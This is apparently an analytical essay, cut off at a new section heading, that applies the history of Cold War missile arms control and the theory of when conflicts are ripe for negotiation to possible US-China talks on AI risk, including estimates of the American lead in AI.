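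Kosygin already knew the American argument. In London that February, the British foreign secretary told him that defences would set off another round of offensive weapons, and Kosygin said he fully understood this, according to an American official's notes from the British record (*British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs*, 1967, National Security Archive). He still called the position "obscurantism and misanthropy". Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had pointed out that offensive missiles cost less than defences, and Kosygin asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He thought governments that gave up defences would spend the savings on more missiles.

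Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. According to Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin said on the first day that offensive weapons, far more than anti-ballistic missiles, were the root of the tension. McNamara told him that the United States wanted limits on both. Kosygin said he would agree if the talks covered offensive and defensive arms together, so the two men seemed to want the same thing. But according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin objected two days later that the Americans were offering to discuss "defensive systems only". Johnson repeated that he meant both. Kosygin added that he saw no real prospects while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

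The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought there had probably been a misunderstanding. In August he told his American counterpart in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, that McNamara should have made his case to Kosygin in private. He also said that a diplomat found it hard to win this argument at home, because opponents could raise technical points he could not dispute. In a letter published by the National Security Archive (1967), Thompson wrote that he took these opponents to be the Soviet military and inferred that there had been a long debate inside the government. A misunderstanding could explain why Kosygin kept rejecting an offer the Americans had not made, but not his response in London, where he had followed the reasoning and disagreed with it.

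By the end of the year, some well-connected people in Moscow were talking differently. American and Soviet scientists and scholars met there from 28 to 30 December 1967, and the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* contains the American record. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, opened by saying that offensive weapons and ABM systems were parts of the same problem. Jack Ruina, an American engineer, agreed that nobody could assess them separately. His colleague George Rathjens gave the example that the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads in response to ABMs. Paul Doty, who led the American group, said the two sides could usefully discuss specifics only if they shared a view of the problem.

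In May 1968 Johnson proposed that the two governments jointly announce negotiations on offensive and defensive missiles. Kosygin agreed on 27 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that year's letters, and they made the announcement on 1 July. In August they were due to announce a summit and a start date for the talks, but Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia the day before, and Johnson called both off. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, under President Nixon.

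The invasion delayed the talks by fifteen months, but the two sides did not have to renegotiate what they would cover. Their priorities, however, had changed. Moscow now mainly wanted to limit America's technologically advanced ABMs, while Washington wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. In May 1971 they agreed to deal with both. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defensive sites, and a separate five-year agreement froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union.

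### How much the shared idea explains

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) attributes the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty largely to an epistemic community, a network of recognized experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want the same policy. American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control, the US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. In Adler's account, leaders needed the experts because two nuclear-armed states had never fought a nuclear war, so any belief about how one might start had to come from theory.

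American scientists proposed an ABM treaty to Soviet colleagues in 1964, and von Hippel writes in *Arms control physics* that Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich later helped persuade their government. But *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's case study of the scientists' meetings, found only weak evidence that the meetings changed the Soviet position. Rani thought it just as likely that Soviet leaders would have accepted limits anyway. Adler himself lists other Soviet motives, including fear of American technology, a desire to preserve near-parity, and the hope of saving money.

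The Moscow record also suggests that the Americans were learning too. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet participant, said he was pleased to hear them discuss offence and defence together, which he considered a change since a 1964 meeting in India. He recalled that Soviet disarmament proposals had always covered both. Doty answered that those proposals had been too vague to use. Even so, the Soviets had their own reasons for linking the two, and the Americans had to convince them that the aim was not to limit defences alone.

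In *What History Can Teach*, the historian James Cameron (2020) objects more broadly that if both governments had mainly wanted a stable balance, they should have restricted the technologies that made a first strike more tempting, such as missiles with several warheads aimed at different targets. The 1972 agreements did not restrict these, and Nixon's officials defended the deal partly by pointing to the American lead in warheads. Cameron thinks the superpowers used arms control to contain threats to their joint dominance, including a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons to poorer countries, and unrest at home and among their allies. Nixon in particular needed a success while the Vietnam War dragged on. He used the theorists' language in public but privately doubted the agreements.

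Even American officials disagreed about what the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was for. Maurer shows that the secretary of state and the head of the arms control agency wanted to ban ABMs because they thought them destabilising. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy thought American ABM technology was better than Soviet technology and wanted to exploit it. They accepted low limits only after the Senate came within one vote of refusing to fund the programme in August 1969. Laird wanted the Soviet Union limited to two sites if Congress would pay for only two American ones.

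Cameron and Maurer weaken the claim that a shared theory caused the treaty, but only the theory could give both governments a reason to put two kinds of weapon into one bargain. The two governments did not have to agree on why they were making it, just as Egypt and Israel did not have to over the Sinai.

### Four candidates for AI

The two governments could define the problem as misuse of AI by non-state groups, loss of control over AI systems, military use, or the race between the two countries.

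In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared documents that governments and companies in the two countries wrote for domestic readers. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, coded 430 passages, and judged how similarly the two countries understood each risk. The match was strong for only two risks: users being told too little about how a system works, and systems failing in normal use. It was moderate for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons. The two countries therefore agreed most on ordinary product faults, which hardly need a treaty. The comparison is also dated, because most of the American passages came from the executive branch, especially President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has revoked.

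Officials in both capitals describe the danger of misuse by non-state groups in similar terms. Bessent gave it as the reason for the talks in May 2026. In September, according to the Chinese account quoted in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", but he did not say whose misuse he meant.

The American and Chinese documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read differ in how they assess a model's danger. Biden's order focused on how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. A Chinese state think tank treated hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, when it tested models. A model could pass such a test by refusing to name a poison and still help a trained chemist fix a failed synthesis. A Chinese standards committee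 added chemical and biological weapons to a draft safety standard in 2024, but removed them from a later draft.

American officials also worry that China itself will misuse AI. Siddiqui and colleagues cite an American order restricting investment in "countries of concern", whose drafters feared that AI products would strengthen those countries' cyber forces. Even if Beijing worried as much about terrorists misusing AI, that would not persuade it to accept being treated as one of the misusers.

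Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in 2023, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). But in the documents from spring 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found much more American than Chinese discussion of models that copy themselves or evade oversight.

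Since then the emphasis has partly reversed. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder said its results resembled his company's. Xi now says that AI must stay under human control. Stan reports that Trump called fears about AI a hoax in September 2026 and told the United Nations that he would reject any global mechanism to control it. Treasury Secretary Bessent has spoken more cautiously, and American laboratories still publish a great deal on the subject. But Chinese officials would get different answers from Trump and Bessent about whether loss of control is a real danger.

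On military use, experts have gone further than officials. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which came out of that dialogue, argues that the two countries must first agree on how to rank the ways a crisis could start, such as a faulty model or an unauthorised cyberattack. They could rank them by probability and seriousness, although nobody has the data to estimate the probabilities. They could also rank them by the number of scenarios they can foresee, or by how soon armed forces will use the technology.

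Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said the two countries should start with systems close to deployment while watching for new ones that might arrive suddenly. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, suggested that they agree on definitions of dangerous actions, including what separates an intentional disruption from an accident. The two experts could thus discuss the same list, but the only point their governments have put in writing, in the November 2024 statement, is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

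The race itself is the problem that most resembles the missile problem of 1967, because each country's effort is a reason for the other's. Sun warns of an "intelligentized arms race" and wants the two armed forces to give notice of new deployments, but senior American officials tend to see a contest their country should win. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the future of AI "will be won by building". Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which makes American restrictions the problem rather than the speed of development.

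The American and Chinese delegations brought these two definitions to their talks in Geneva in 2024. As Singer describes it, the Americans came to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese came hoping to get export controls lifted. They would have had different agendas even if their expertise had been better matched.

### Words that hide a difference

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American safety researcher could agree with that phrase, but Kimmel points out that such terms can refer either to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology and security against foreign threats. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the two meanings are easy to confuse in translation. If "controllable" means protected against foreign threats, a Chinese model running on Chinese chips is more controllable than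 one that depends on American suppliers, regardless of what the model might do if it escaped.

The term "human control" is also vague. Sun notes that in many weapons systems officially under human control, the person only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. A general might count that as control, but an engineer worried about an AI agent would mean the ability to notice what the agent is doing and shut it down.

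In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, warned that the risks of AI could grow greatly as machines approached or passed human intelligence. The American term "super intelligence" no longer singles out such machines, because Washington now applies it to all AI. An "SI incident" could be a fault in a customer-service program or the escape of a system more capable than its makers. Officials who want to discuss the second kind now need another name for it.

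Vague language can help governments start talking, and some vagueness about motives helped produce the ABM Treaty. But according to Maurer, its drafters defined the parts of an ABM system precisely enough to restrict the power of search radars. Neither the United States nor China has proposed a similarly precise definition of a frontier model or of losing control of one.

### What two groups of experts would discuss

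Kimmel wanted to know which subjects the two countries could discuss productively despite their political tensions. He surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track 2 talks on AI or in AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on how likely a government dialogue was to make meaningful progress and on how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

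Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave a better than even chance to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

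Kimmel had only thirteen respondents, so one or two different people could have changed the order of the topics. He found his respondents through his own contacts and some referrals, and the officials had all served on the American side. A similar group in Beijing might have put the military topics or access to technology first. He also asked about progress in a dialogue, and someone could expect useful talks on biosecurity but see no chance of a treaty.

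The gap between the groups may still be informative. The former officials had seen China suspend military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. People who work on AI safety know more about the models but have seen fewer negotiations collapse.

Siddiqui and colleagues reached a similar list by reading documents, but Kimmel took some of his topics from their paper, so the two results are not independent. They recommended that the governments discuss how to test models for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. They hoped the two sides could agree on thresholds that no model should cross. Standards bodies would handle reliability, and companies would handle the labelling of AI-generated content. Unofficial dialogues would discuss newer ideas, such as registering models trained with more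 than a certain amount of computing power. Their recommendations did not include nuclear risk, one of the two topics the former officials considered feasible.

### Starting with the easiest problem

Of the four candidates, misuse by non-state groups comes closest to meeting the first condition for a negotiation. Both governments have named it as a risk, each would gain from the other's precautions, and neither has to call the other the threat. Kimmel wants a working group to start with misuse, first through exchanges of information that require little of either side and then through closer cooperation. Singer also favours a narrow conversation about extreme risks over a grand bargain.

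The Cold War gives this approach some support. Before the superpowers limited their own missiles, they worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to restrict their own arsenals, since it committed them only to pursue disarmament. But Cameron thinks that negotiating it taught each side that the other shared its fears. Johnson and Kosygin chose the day it opened for signature to announce the missile talks.

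An easy first agreement can also make it easier to carry on as before. The 1963 test ban stopped tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. McNamara told the Senate that this could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers but not warheads, so they kept adding warheads. Leaving the hard part out of the definition may be what gets an agreement signed, but each side can then see where it is still free to compete.

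The same could happen with AI. If the two governments define the problem as terrorists, neither has to explain what its own laboratories or armed forces are doing. Kimmel acknowledges a suspicion that either side might like talks for this reason, to look responsible or to "stall the development of binding instruments". This is a serious risk because, as Stein found, early talks determine what later ones exclude.

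How easily the two governments could agree on misuse depends largely on which part of the problem they take up. They could warn each other about criminal gangs without limiting anyone's models. Keeping a dangerous capability away from criminals would require limits in both countries, because one country's caution achieves little if a company in the other publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download. That would bring China's open models into the talks and make agreement harder. It would also give the governments something to trade, since each could agree to hold back models that failed a common test for help with biological weapons if the other did the same.

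## When a conflict is ripe for negotiation

Even if Washington and Beijing saw the danger the same way, each might still prefer to deal with it alone. Saunders used the term "commitment to negotiate" for the decision to try bargaining instead. Zartman's theory of ripeness, which he developed from the early 1980s, is the best-known account of when leaders make that decision.

Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that timing comes first in negotiation, whereas most scholars had looked for the right proposal, whether a midpoint between two positions or a trade that left both sides better off. He thinks the ideas that end a conflict have usually been around for years, and the parties take them up only when their own attempts to win have failed and left them in a painful position.

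### What makes a moment ripe

A conflict is ripe for negotiation when both parties believe two things. The first is that they are in a mutually hurting stalemate, in which neither can win by escalating and the deadlock is painful for both. The second is that there is a way out, meaning that a negotiated solution is possible and the other side is willing to look for one. The pain need not be equal or have the same cause, and neither party needs to have a particular settlement in mind.

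The stalemate can become more urgent when a catastrophe is approaching, or when the parties have just suffered or escaped one. Zartman compares the stalemate to a plateau that stretches ahead without relief, and the catastrophe to a precipice. The catastrophe gives leaders a deadline or a lesson, but he leaves it out of the definition because a long deadlock can be painful enough without it.

In El Salvador in November 1989, left-wing rebels launched their largest offensive of the civil war and fought their way into the capital. They failed to overthrow the government or start a popular uprising, but the army could not protect the country's elites, let alone crush the rebels. Álvaro de Soto, the United Nations mediator, thought the offensive showed both sides that neither could win, and that serious negotiation became possible only then.

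Zartman claims that ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations to begin, but not sufficient. Someone has to act while the conflict is ripe, and if nobody does, leaders may lose faith in talks or find new hope of winning. The theory covers only the start of negotiations, so a failed round of talks does not disprove it.

A hurting stalemate, in Zartman's sense, depends on what the leaders perceive. It exists if they believe they are in one, even on flimsy evidence, but not if only outsiders see the deadlock. Facts still matter, because heavy losses are hard to ignore and a mediator can point to them. The leaders may also be responding to harm they expect in the future. Zartman's example is South Africa, where the white government and its opponents negotiated from 1990 to 1994 because both foresaw a catastrophe, not because of the casualties they had already suffered.

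Zartman also describes ripening in terms of game theory, as a change from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. In both games, each side ranks four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Fighting on while the other side stops ranks 4, and both stopping ranks 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, both fighting on ranks 2 and stopping alone ranks 1, so a side does better by fighting whatever the other does. In chicken, stopping alone ranks 2 and both fighting on ranks 1, so a side that expects the other to keep fighting would rather stop. It would still prefer the other side to stop first, which is one reason a ripe moment can pass without a settlement.

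### Talks that begin with the hope of gain

Parties might also negotiate because an agreement looks attractive, even though the conflict is not hurting them much. Zartman calls this a mutually enticing opportunity. He found few examples, among them the 1991 Madrid conference on the Middle East and perhaps some border disputes that neighbours settled so they could develop the area together. He explains this rarity with prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

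The attraction of a settlement matters more once talks are under way. Zartman (2007), in *Ripeness revisited*, argues that parties who negotiate only to escape pain tend to stop at a ceasefire, which is likely to fail when one side thinks it can break the deadlock. He cites the 1984 Lusaka agreement in southern Africa as an example. For a lasting settlement, negotiators have to turn their vague sense of a way out into terms that both sides prefer to the status quo.

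### Readiness, and the Oslo talks

The social psychologist Dean Pruitt rebuilt the theory around each party's readiness, which is a matter of degree, instead of ripeness, which describes both sides together and is either present or absent. In his account, a party's readiness rises with its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that talks will produce an agreement. Its motivation grows as it sees that it is not winning and that the conflict's burdens or risks are intolerable. Pressure from powerful outsiders can also increase its readiness. A party needs less readiness to explore talks than to enter formal ones.

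Because motivation and optimism are matters of degree, a lot of one can make up for too little of the other. A desperate government may try talks that it expects to fail, even though the conflict is not ripe by Zartman's definition because the government sees no way out. Schiff found something like this in Aceh, an Indonesian province where rebels fought for independence until 2005. Before the talks, motivation rose significantly on both sides. Optimism rose moderately in the government, but the rebels became more hopeful only during the negotiations. This is a single case, and Schiff concluded that it also raised questions about readiness theory's scientific status.

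The Oslo talks of 1993 show why it can help to look at each party separately. Someone asking whether the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was ripe would look for a deadlock that hurt both sides, but Pruitt found that each side had its own troubles, some of which came from a third party, the Islamist movement Hamas.

Israel's new Labour government wanted moderate Palestinians to run their own affairs in part of the occupied territories. It hoped this would prevent another uprising and slow the rise of Hamas. It was already negotiating with such moderates, but found that they could not agree to anything without the PLO's approval. The PLO had lost most of its income, and its leaders worried that Palestinians would turn to Hamas. The PLO needed territory to govern, and for that it needed Israel. Each side therefore wanted the other's help as well as an end to its attacks. Pruitt calls this positive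 interdependence and thinks it made the talks unusually friendly.

The Israeli government became hopeful enough to send diplomats only after Israeli academics close to it had met PLO officials five times over about four months and worked out the framework of a settlement. A mediator who waited for both sides to see a way out might never have arranged the first meeting. Pruitt's theory suggests starting exploratory contacts earlier, once both sides are motivated. Zartman could accept this, since he also thinks mediators can help a conflict ripen.

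The talks could begin even if the leaders' reasons for them were unsound. Pruitt notes that the PLO later failed to prevent a new uprising or restrain Hamas, perhaps because it no longer needed Israel's help after the agreements. *Explaining Oslo*, a comparison of three theories, similarly concludes that ripeness explains why the talks began but not how they turned out.

### Objections

Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner (2003), in *Evaluating “Ripeness” and “Hurting Stalemate” in Mediated International Conflicts*, argue that scholars have typically used the idea of ripeness in a circular way, calling a moment ripe because talks began. By that definition, nobody could ever find talks that began without ripeness. Zartman replies that pain, deadlock and a way out leave evidence that a researcher can find whether or not negotiations follow.

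That answers the logical objection, but experienced diplomats still disagree about whether a given conflict is ripe. In June 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, left Belgrade convinced that Yugoslavia's leaders did not feel enough danger to talk seriously. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the peace in Bosnia, called this "a crucial misreading". Yawanarajah (2016), in *Ripe, Ready or Strategic?*, complains that mediators can recognise the right moment only in hindsight. Pruitt (2005), in *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, concedes that ripeness theory and readiness theory both explain past peace processes better than they predict new ones.

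Pain can also make a party fight harder. When Iran held American diplomats hostage from 1979 to 1981, American pressure gave Iran's leaders another reason to resist, because they saw yielding as a betrayal of their cause. Zartman answers that parties normally try to break out of a deadlock before they accept it, and that even true believers must eventually meet their material needs. He admits, however, that the theory can't be used to predict when a party will switch from fighting harder to giving in. Growing pain alone is therefore poor evidence that talks are near.

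Leaders may also negotiate for side benefits, such as time to rearm or relief from foreign pressure. Zartman limits his claim to sincere negotiations, although he accepts that motives are often mixed and hard to tell apart at the start. Eric Min, a political scientist at UCLA, examines insincere negotiations in *Words of War*. According to the university, his data cover more than 1,700 battles and 189 periods of negotiation in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Min finds that strong outside pressure makes talks more likely, but that when the fighting is also indecisive, the talks are usually insincere and may prolong the war.

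This is awkward for Zartman, because a stalemate looks like indecisive fighting from the outside. He could reply that neither side sees a stalemate while it still hopes to win. Even so, a military deadlock and a round of talks are not enough to make a moment ripe. Min (2020), in *Talking While Fighting*, also found that negotiations have been more frequent in wars since 1945 but are a much weaker sign that the war is about to end. Some parties may feign readiness for decades. Schwartz and Gilboa, in *The False Readiness Theory*, accuse the PLO of doing so, which is hard to reconcile with Pruitt's account of its motives in 1993.

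Both theories first focused on leaders, but people within a government can disagree. Zartman cites Stephen Stedman's study of the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe. Stedman concluded that only some of the parties had to see a stalemate, that the soldiers' view of it mattered most, and that a new leader might see one where his predecessor had not. Pruitt measures ripeness by the breadth of the coalition, on both sides, that is ready to negotiate. The better organised or armed the extremists are, the broader this coalition must be to absorb or neutralise them. This approach is more realistic but makes the theory harder to apply, especially to a government like China's, whose officials rarely disagree in public.

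### What the tests found

Schrodt and colleagues tried to detect ripeness in news reports. They used a computer program to sort reported events into conflict, cooperation and negotiation for four cases: the Balkans, West Africa, Israel and Lebanon, and Israel and the Palestinians. Each case had between 154 and 284 months of data. They then checked how negotiation in a given month was related to conflict up to twenty months before and after.

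If a hurting stalemate leads to talks and the talks relieve it, conflict should be high before the talks and lower afterwards. The level of conflict did not fit this pattern, because it stayed high after talks. The change in conflict fit better. The researchers measured this change by subtracting the number of conflict events in the six months ending eight months earlier from the number in the latest six months, so a positive result meant that the conflict had escalated.

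By this measure, escalation came 12 to 14 months before talks between Israel and the Palestinians, and at about the same time as talks in the Balkans and Lebanon. In West Africa, it peaked after the talks. Conflict later declined in all four cases, usually after 8 to 12 months, but after 12 to 16 months in the Israeli-Palestinian case. The result fits Zartman's precipice better than his plateau, since talks were associated with worsening rather than steady violence.

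Schrodt and colleagues called their study a mixed success. Reported cooperation also fell after negotiations, possibly because journalists lost interest when the violence subsided. The researchers counted events because they thought it impossible to identify leaders' perceptions in advance, so they could not test the part of the theory that Zartman considers essential. They cite a similar finding by Mooradian and Druckman on Nagorno-Karabakh, where mediation between Armenians and Azerbaijanis worked only after eleven months of heavy casualties.

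Other research gives less support to waiting for the pain to build. Regan and Stam, cited by Yawanarajah, found that mediation shortened disputes when it came early or late but tended to prolong them in between. In *Moments of Opportunity*, Greig (2001) found that the conditions for short-term success in mediation between long-standing rivals differed considerably from those for lasting improvement.

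Much of the remaining evidence comes from conflicts that ended in agreements, including the three in Pruitt's article and the five in Lieberfeld's study of leadership change. Such cases are the right test of whether ripeness is necessary, because they can show whether talks ever succeeded without it, but they don't show how often leaders felt trapped in a painful deadlock and still refused to negotiate.

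### Applying the theory to an arms race

Armies learn from battles whether they can win a war. An arms race gives no such proof, and a country that is behind this year can hope to lead the next. The worst harm lies in the future and may never come. Meanwhile, the race provides jobs and helps politicians win votes. An arms race can easily become what Zartman calls a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate", in which no one is hurt enough to risk negotiating.

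Zartman was pessimistic about preventing conflicts before they escalate, because ripeness is hard to reach that early. He called the ripe moment "the godchild of brinkmanship". His South African example is more hopeful, because fear of the future was enough to make that conflict ripe. But white South Africans could already see signs of that future in strikes, township revolts and a financial crisis brought on by foreign sanctions. Rivals in an arms race may see nothing comparable until a near-disaster such as the Cuban missile crisis.

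The missile talks of 1969 to 1972 suggest that one part of an arms race can be ripe for negotiation while another is not. The Soviets feared American technology and the US Senate was reluctant to pay for it, so both governments had reason to doubt that they would gain from a race in missile defences, although no battle had shown either side that it could not win. The Americans were ahead in warheads and had less reason to stop, and that race continued.

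Few scholars of arms control have asked when great powers are ripe for talks. *Navigating Multipolarity*, by van der Horst and Niu, recommends that they learn from research on peace processes. The paper argues that the field still relies on the Cold War model of two superpowers counting weapons. That model doesn't suit a contest among the United States, Russia and China, or one in which AI, cyber and space technology affect nuclear forces. Peace researchers have long studied negotiations with many parties and connected issues. Their work covers timing, the use of mediators, and whether to begin with the easy questions, the hardest ones, or all of them at once in parallel groups.

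Van der Horst and Niu ask whether the three powers would see more to gain from an arms-control agreement than from a new arms race. They leave the question open but report that many specialists think the time is wrong for three-way talks. Their argument for borrowing is persuasive on the design of talks but weaker on mediators. In a smaller conflict, mediators can sometimes create the stalemate themselves, as NATO did by bombing Serb positions in Bosnia in 1995, but no outsider could do that to the United States and China. Van der Horst and Niu accept that great powers are reluctant to let third parties in and might do so only in a severe crisis.

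That question about timing also leaves out the stalemate, which is half of Zartman's definition. A government might gain from an agreement and still prefer to race because it expects to win. The definition should therefore keep the stalemate but treat victory in an arms race as a lead that a country can hold long enough to use. There is a stalemate when the leaders on each side believe that building more will not give them such a lead, because the rival will catch up or find a counter.

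Pain also has to include harm that leaders expect but have not yet suffered. Roughly, a race hurts a government when the value of the lead, weighted by the chance of winning, is less than the harm from a disaster, weighted by its likelihood, plus the ordinary expense of racing. Two governments that fear the same disaster equally could still reach different answers because one thinks it is ahead. A government that expects the race to do it more harm than good may keep going if it expects to be worse off stopping alone.

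A negotiated way out is also harder to believe in when it depends on an arms agreement rather than a ceasefire. A broken ceasefire is obvious, but a country can break an arms agreement in secret, so its rival must also expect to be able to detect violations.

These changes make the theory fit cases like the missile talks, but they again risk making it circular. Almost anyone can imagine a future disaster, so an analyst who counts expected harm could call nearly every arms race ripe. Whether the AI race meets the revised definition depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing themselves expect, and on whether they act on those expectations.

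### Signs to check before talks begin

Zartman suggests looking for signs of ripeness in what leaders say, such as that the conflict is painful, that they are stuck and that they can't bear further escalation, and then comparing their words with measurable losses. Leaders should also show some sign that they think a deal is possible. USIP's *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a handbook for mediators, similarly separates whether a stalemate exists from how the parties see it. The equivalent signs in an arms race might look like this.

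| Belief | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Building more will not bring victory | Leaders stop promising victory at home, or cut programmes meant to get ahead | Leaders announce crash programmes or a date for overtaking the rival |
| Going on will cost too much | They restrict their own programmes and give the danger as the reason | They mention the danger only when criticising the other side |
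| The other side would accept and keep limits | Their envoys ask what limits it would accept and how to check them | They dismiss its proposals as tricks |
| Enough of the government agrees | Military chiefs and known hardliners take the same view | Only diplomats and scientists do |

A change in what leaders say is more informative than their usual tone. *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don’t—End* links shifts in policy towards a rival to repeated failure at home and abroad, combined with a dramatic change of leadership, so a new leader who inherits a failing policy is also worth watching. Actions that require some sacrifice are better evidence of serious intent than speeches, because a government that wants talks only for show can easily make speeches.

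Some signs that a conflict is ripe for negotiation will come late or stay hidden. The US Senate nearly refused to fund missile defences in August 1969, three months before the missile talks with the Soviet Union opened but more than a year after the two governments had agreed to hold them. Leaders also have reason to hide that a race is hurting them, since a rival who knew might hold out for better terms. Their silence about the harm is therefore weaker evidence against ripeness than a public promise to win would be.

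*Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution* (Cantekin, 2016) recommends judging each party's readiness separately before asking whether the conflict as a whole is ripe. An analyst could do this for Washington and Beijing at regular intervals and publish each judgement with its date, so that others could check it against what the two governments did next.

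## Whether the AI race hurts both sides

Cantekin advises judging each party separately, which suits the AI race because the two governments are in different positions. American companies have the strongest models and far better chips. Chinese companies narrowed the gap in models for most of 2026, but by November the US government and American laboratories were cutting off computing power and model access that the Chinese companies had relied on. The race is a hurting stalemate only if leaders in both countries believe that they cannot gain a lead worth having and that trying will do them more harm than good.

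### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers often express the gap between American and Chinese AI as the time a Chinese model takes to match an earlier American one. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average delay of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

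These figures soon looked dated. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In one independent ranking it beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and trailed only the two newest American models, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have collapsed. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, found the model significantly below the newest frontier systems on cyber tests.

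Other analysts compare scores instead of dates. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released another model in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. But Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had already put it at 2.7% in April. The two measures differed widely in the same spring, so a percentage means little unless readers know which tests produced it. A small difference in scores can also represent months of work if both models are close to the maximum score.

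By autumn, most estimates of the U.S. lead over China fell between two and six months. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put it at two to three months. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's researchers privately estimated three to six. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally said about six. The lead is therefore probably a matter of months, and larger in some fields, such as hacking, than in others.

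The American lead in chips is longer. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite estimates that the West's hold on chips and chipmaking tools has a "half-life" of five to ten years. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part containing that figure, so the figure deserves some caution.

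### What American leaders conclude from the lead

In the same interview, Bessent said that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer networks. On this view, the more harm a Chinese model could do, the more reason Washington has to race.

President Trump wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that his leadership and regulatory powers were enough protection against the risks, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). A leader who thought he was in a stalemate would be unlikely to say this. He may have said it for show, but his government also tightened its chip controls two months later.

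Others in the United States show some signs of doubt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for slowing frontier development so that safety research can catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agree with him. The administration reviews advanced models before release under an officially voluntary scheme, but this precaution doesn't suggest that the president has stopped expecting to win.

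Dodge and Hochberg argue for going "as quickly as possible". They say China wants arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. Their argument depends on China cheating. If both countries stopped, China would stay behind, a poor outcome for a country that hopes to catch up.

Washington might also be able to slow down without a deal. In the LessWrong forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how far behind Chinese models would be if American companies slowed. Some Chinese capability comes from China's own chips, data and researchers, and the rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and training on the answers of American models. If most of it comes from the United States, slower American progress would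 slow China too, and Washington could take more care without a deal. But if China produces most of it itself, it would catch up during the slowdown, and Washington would need an agreement.

### What the race is costing China

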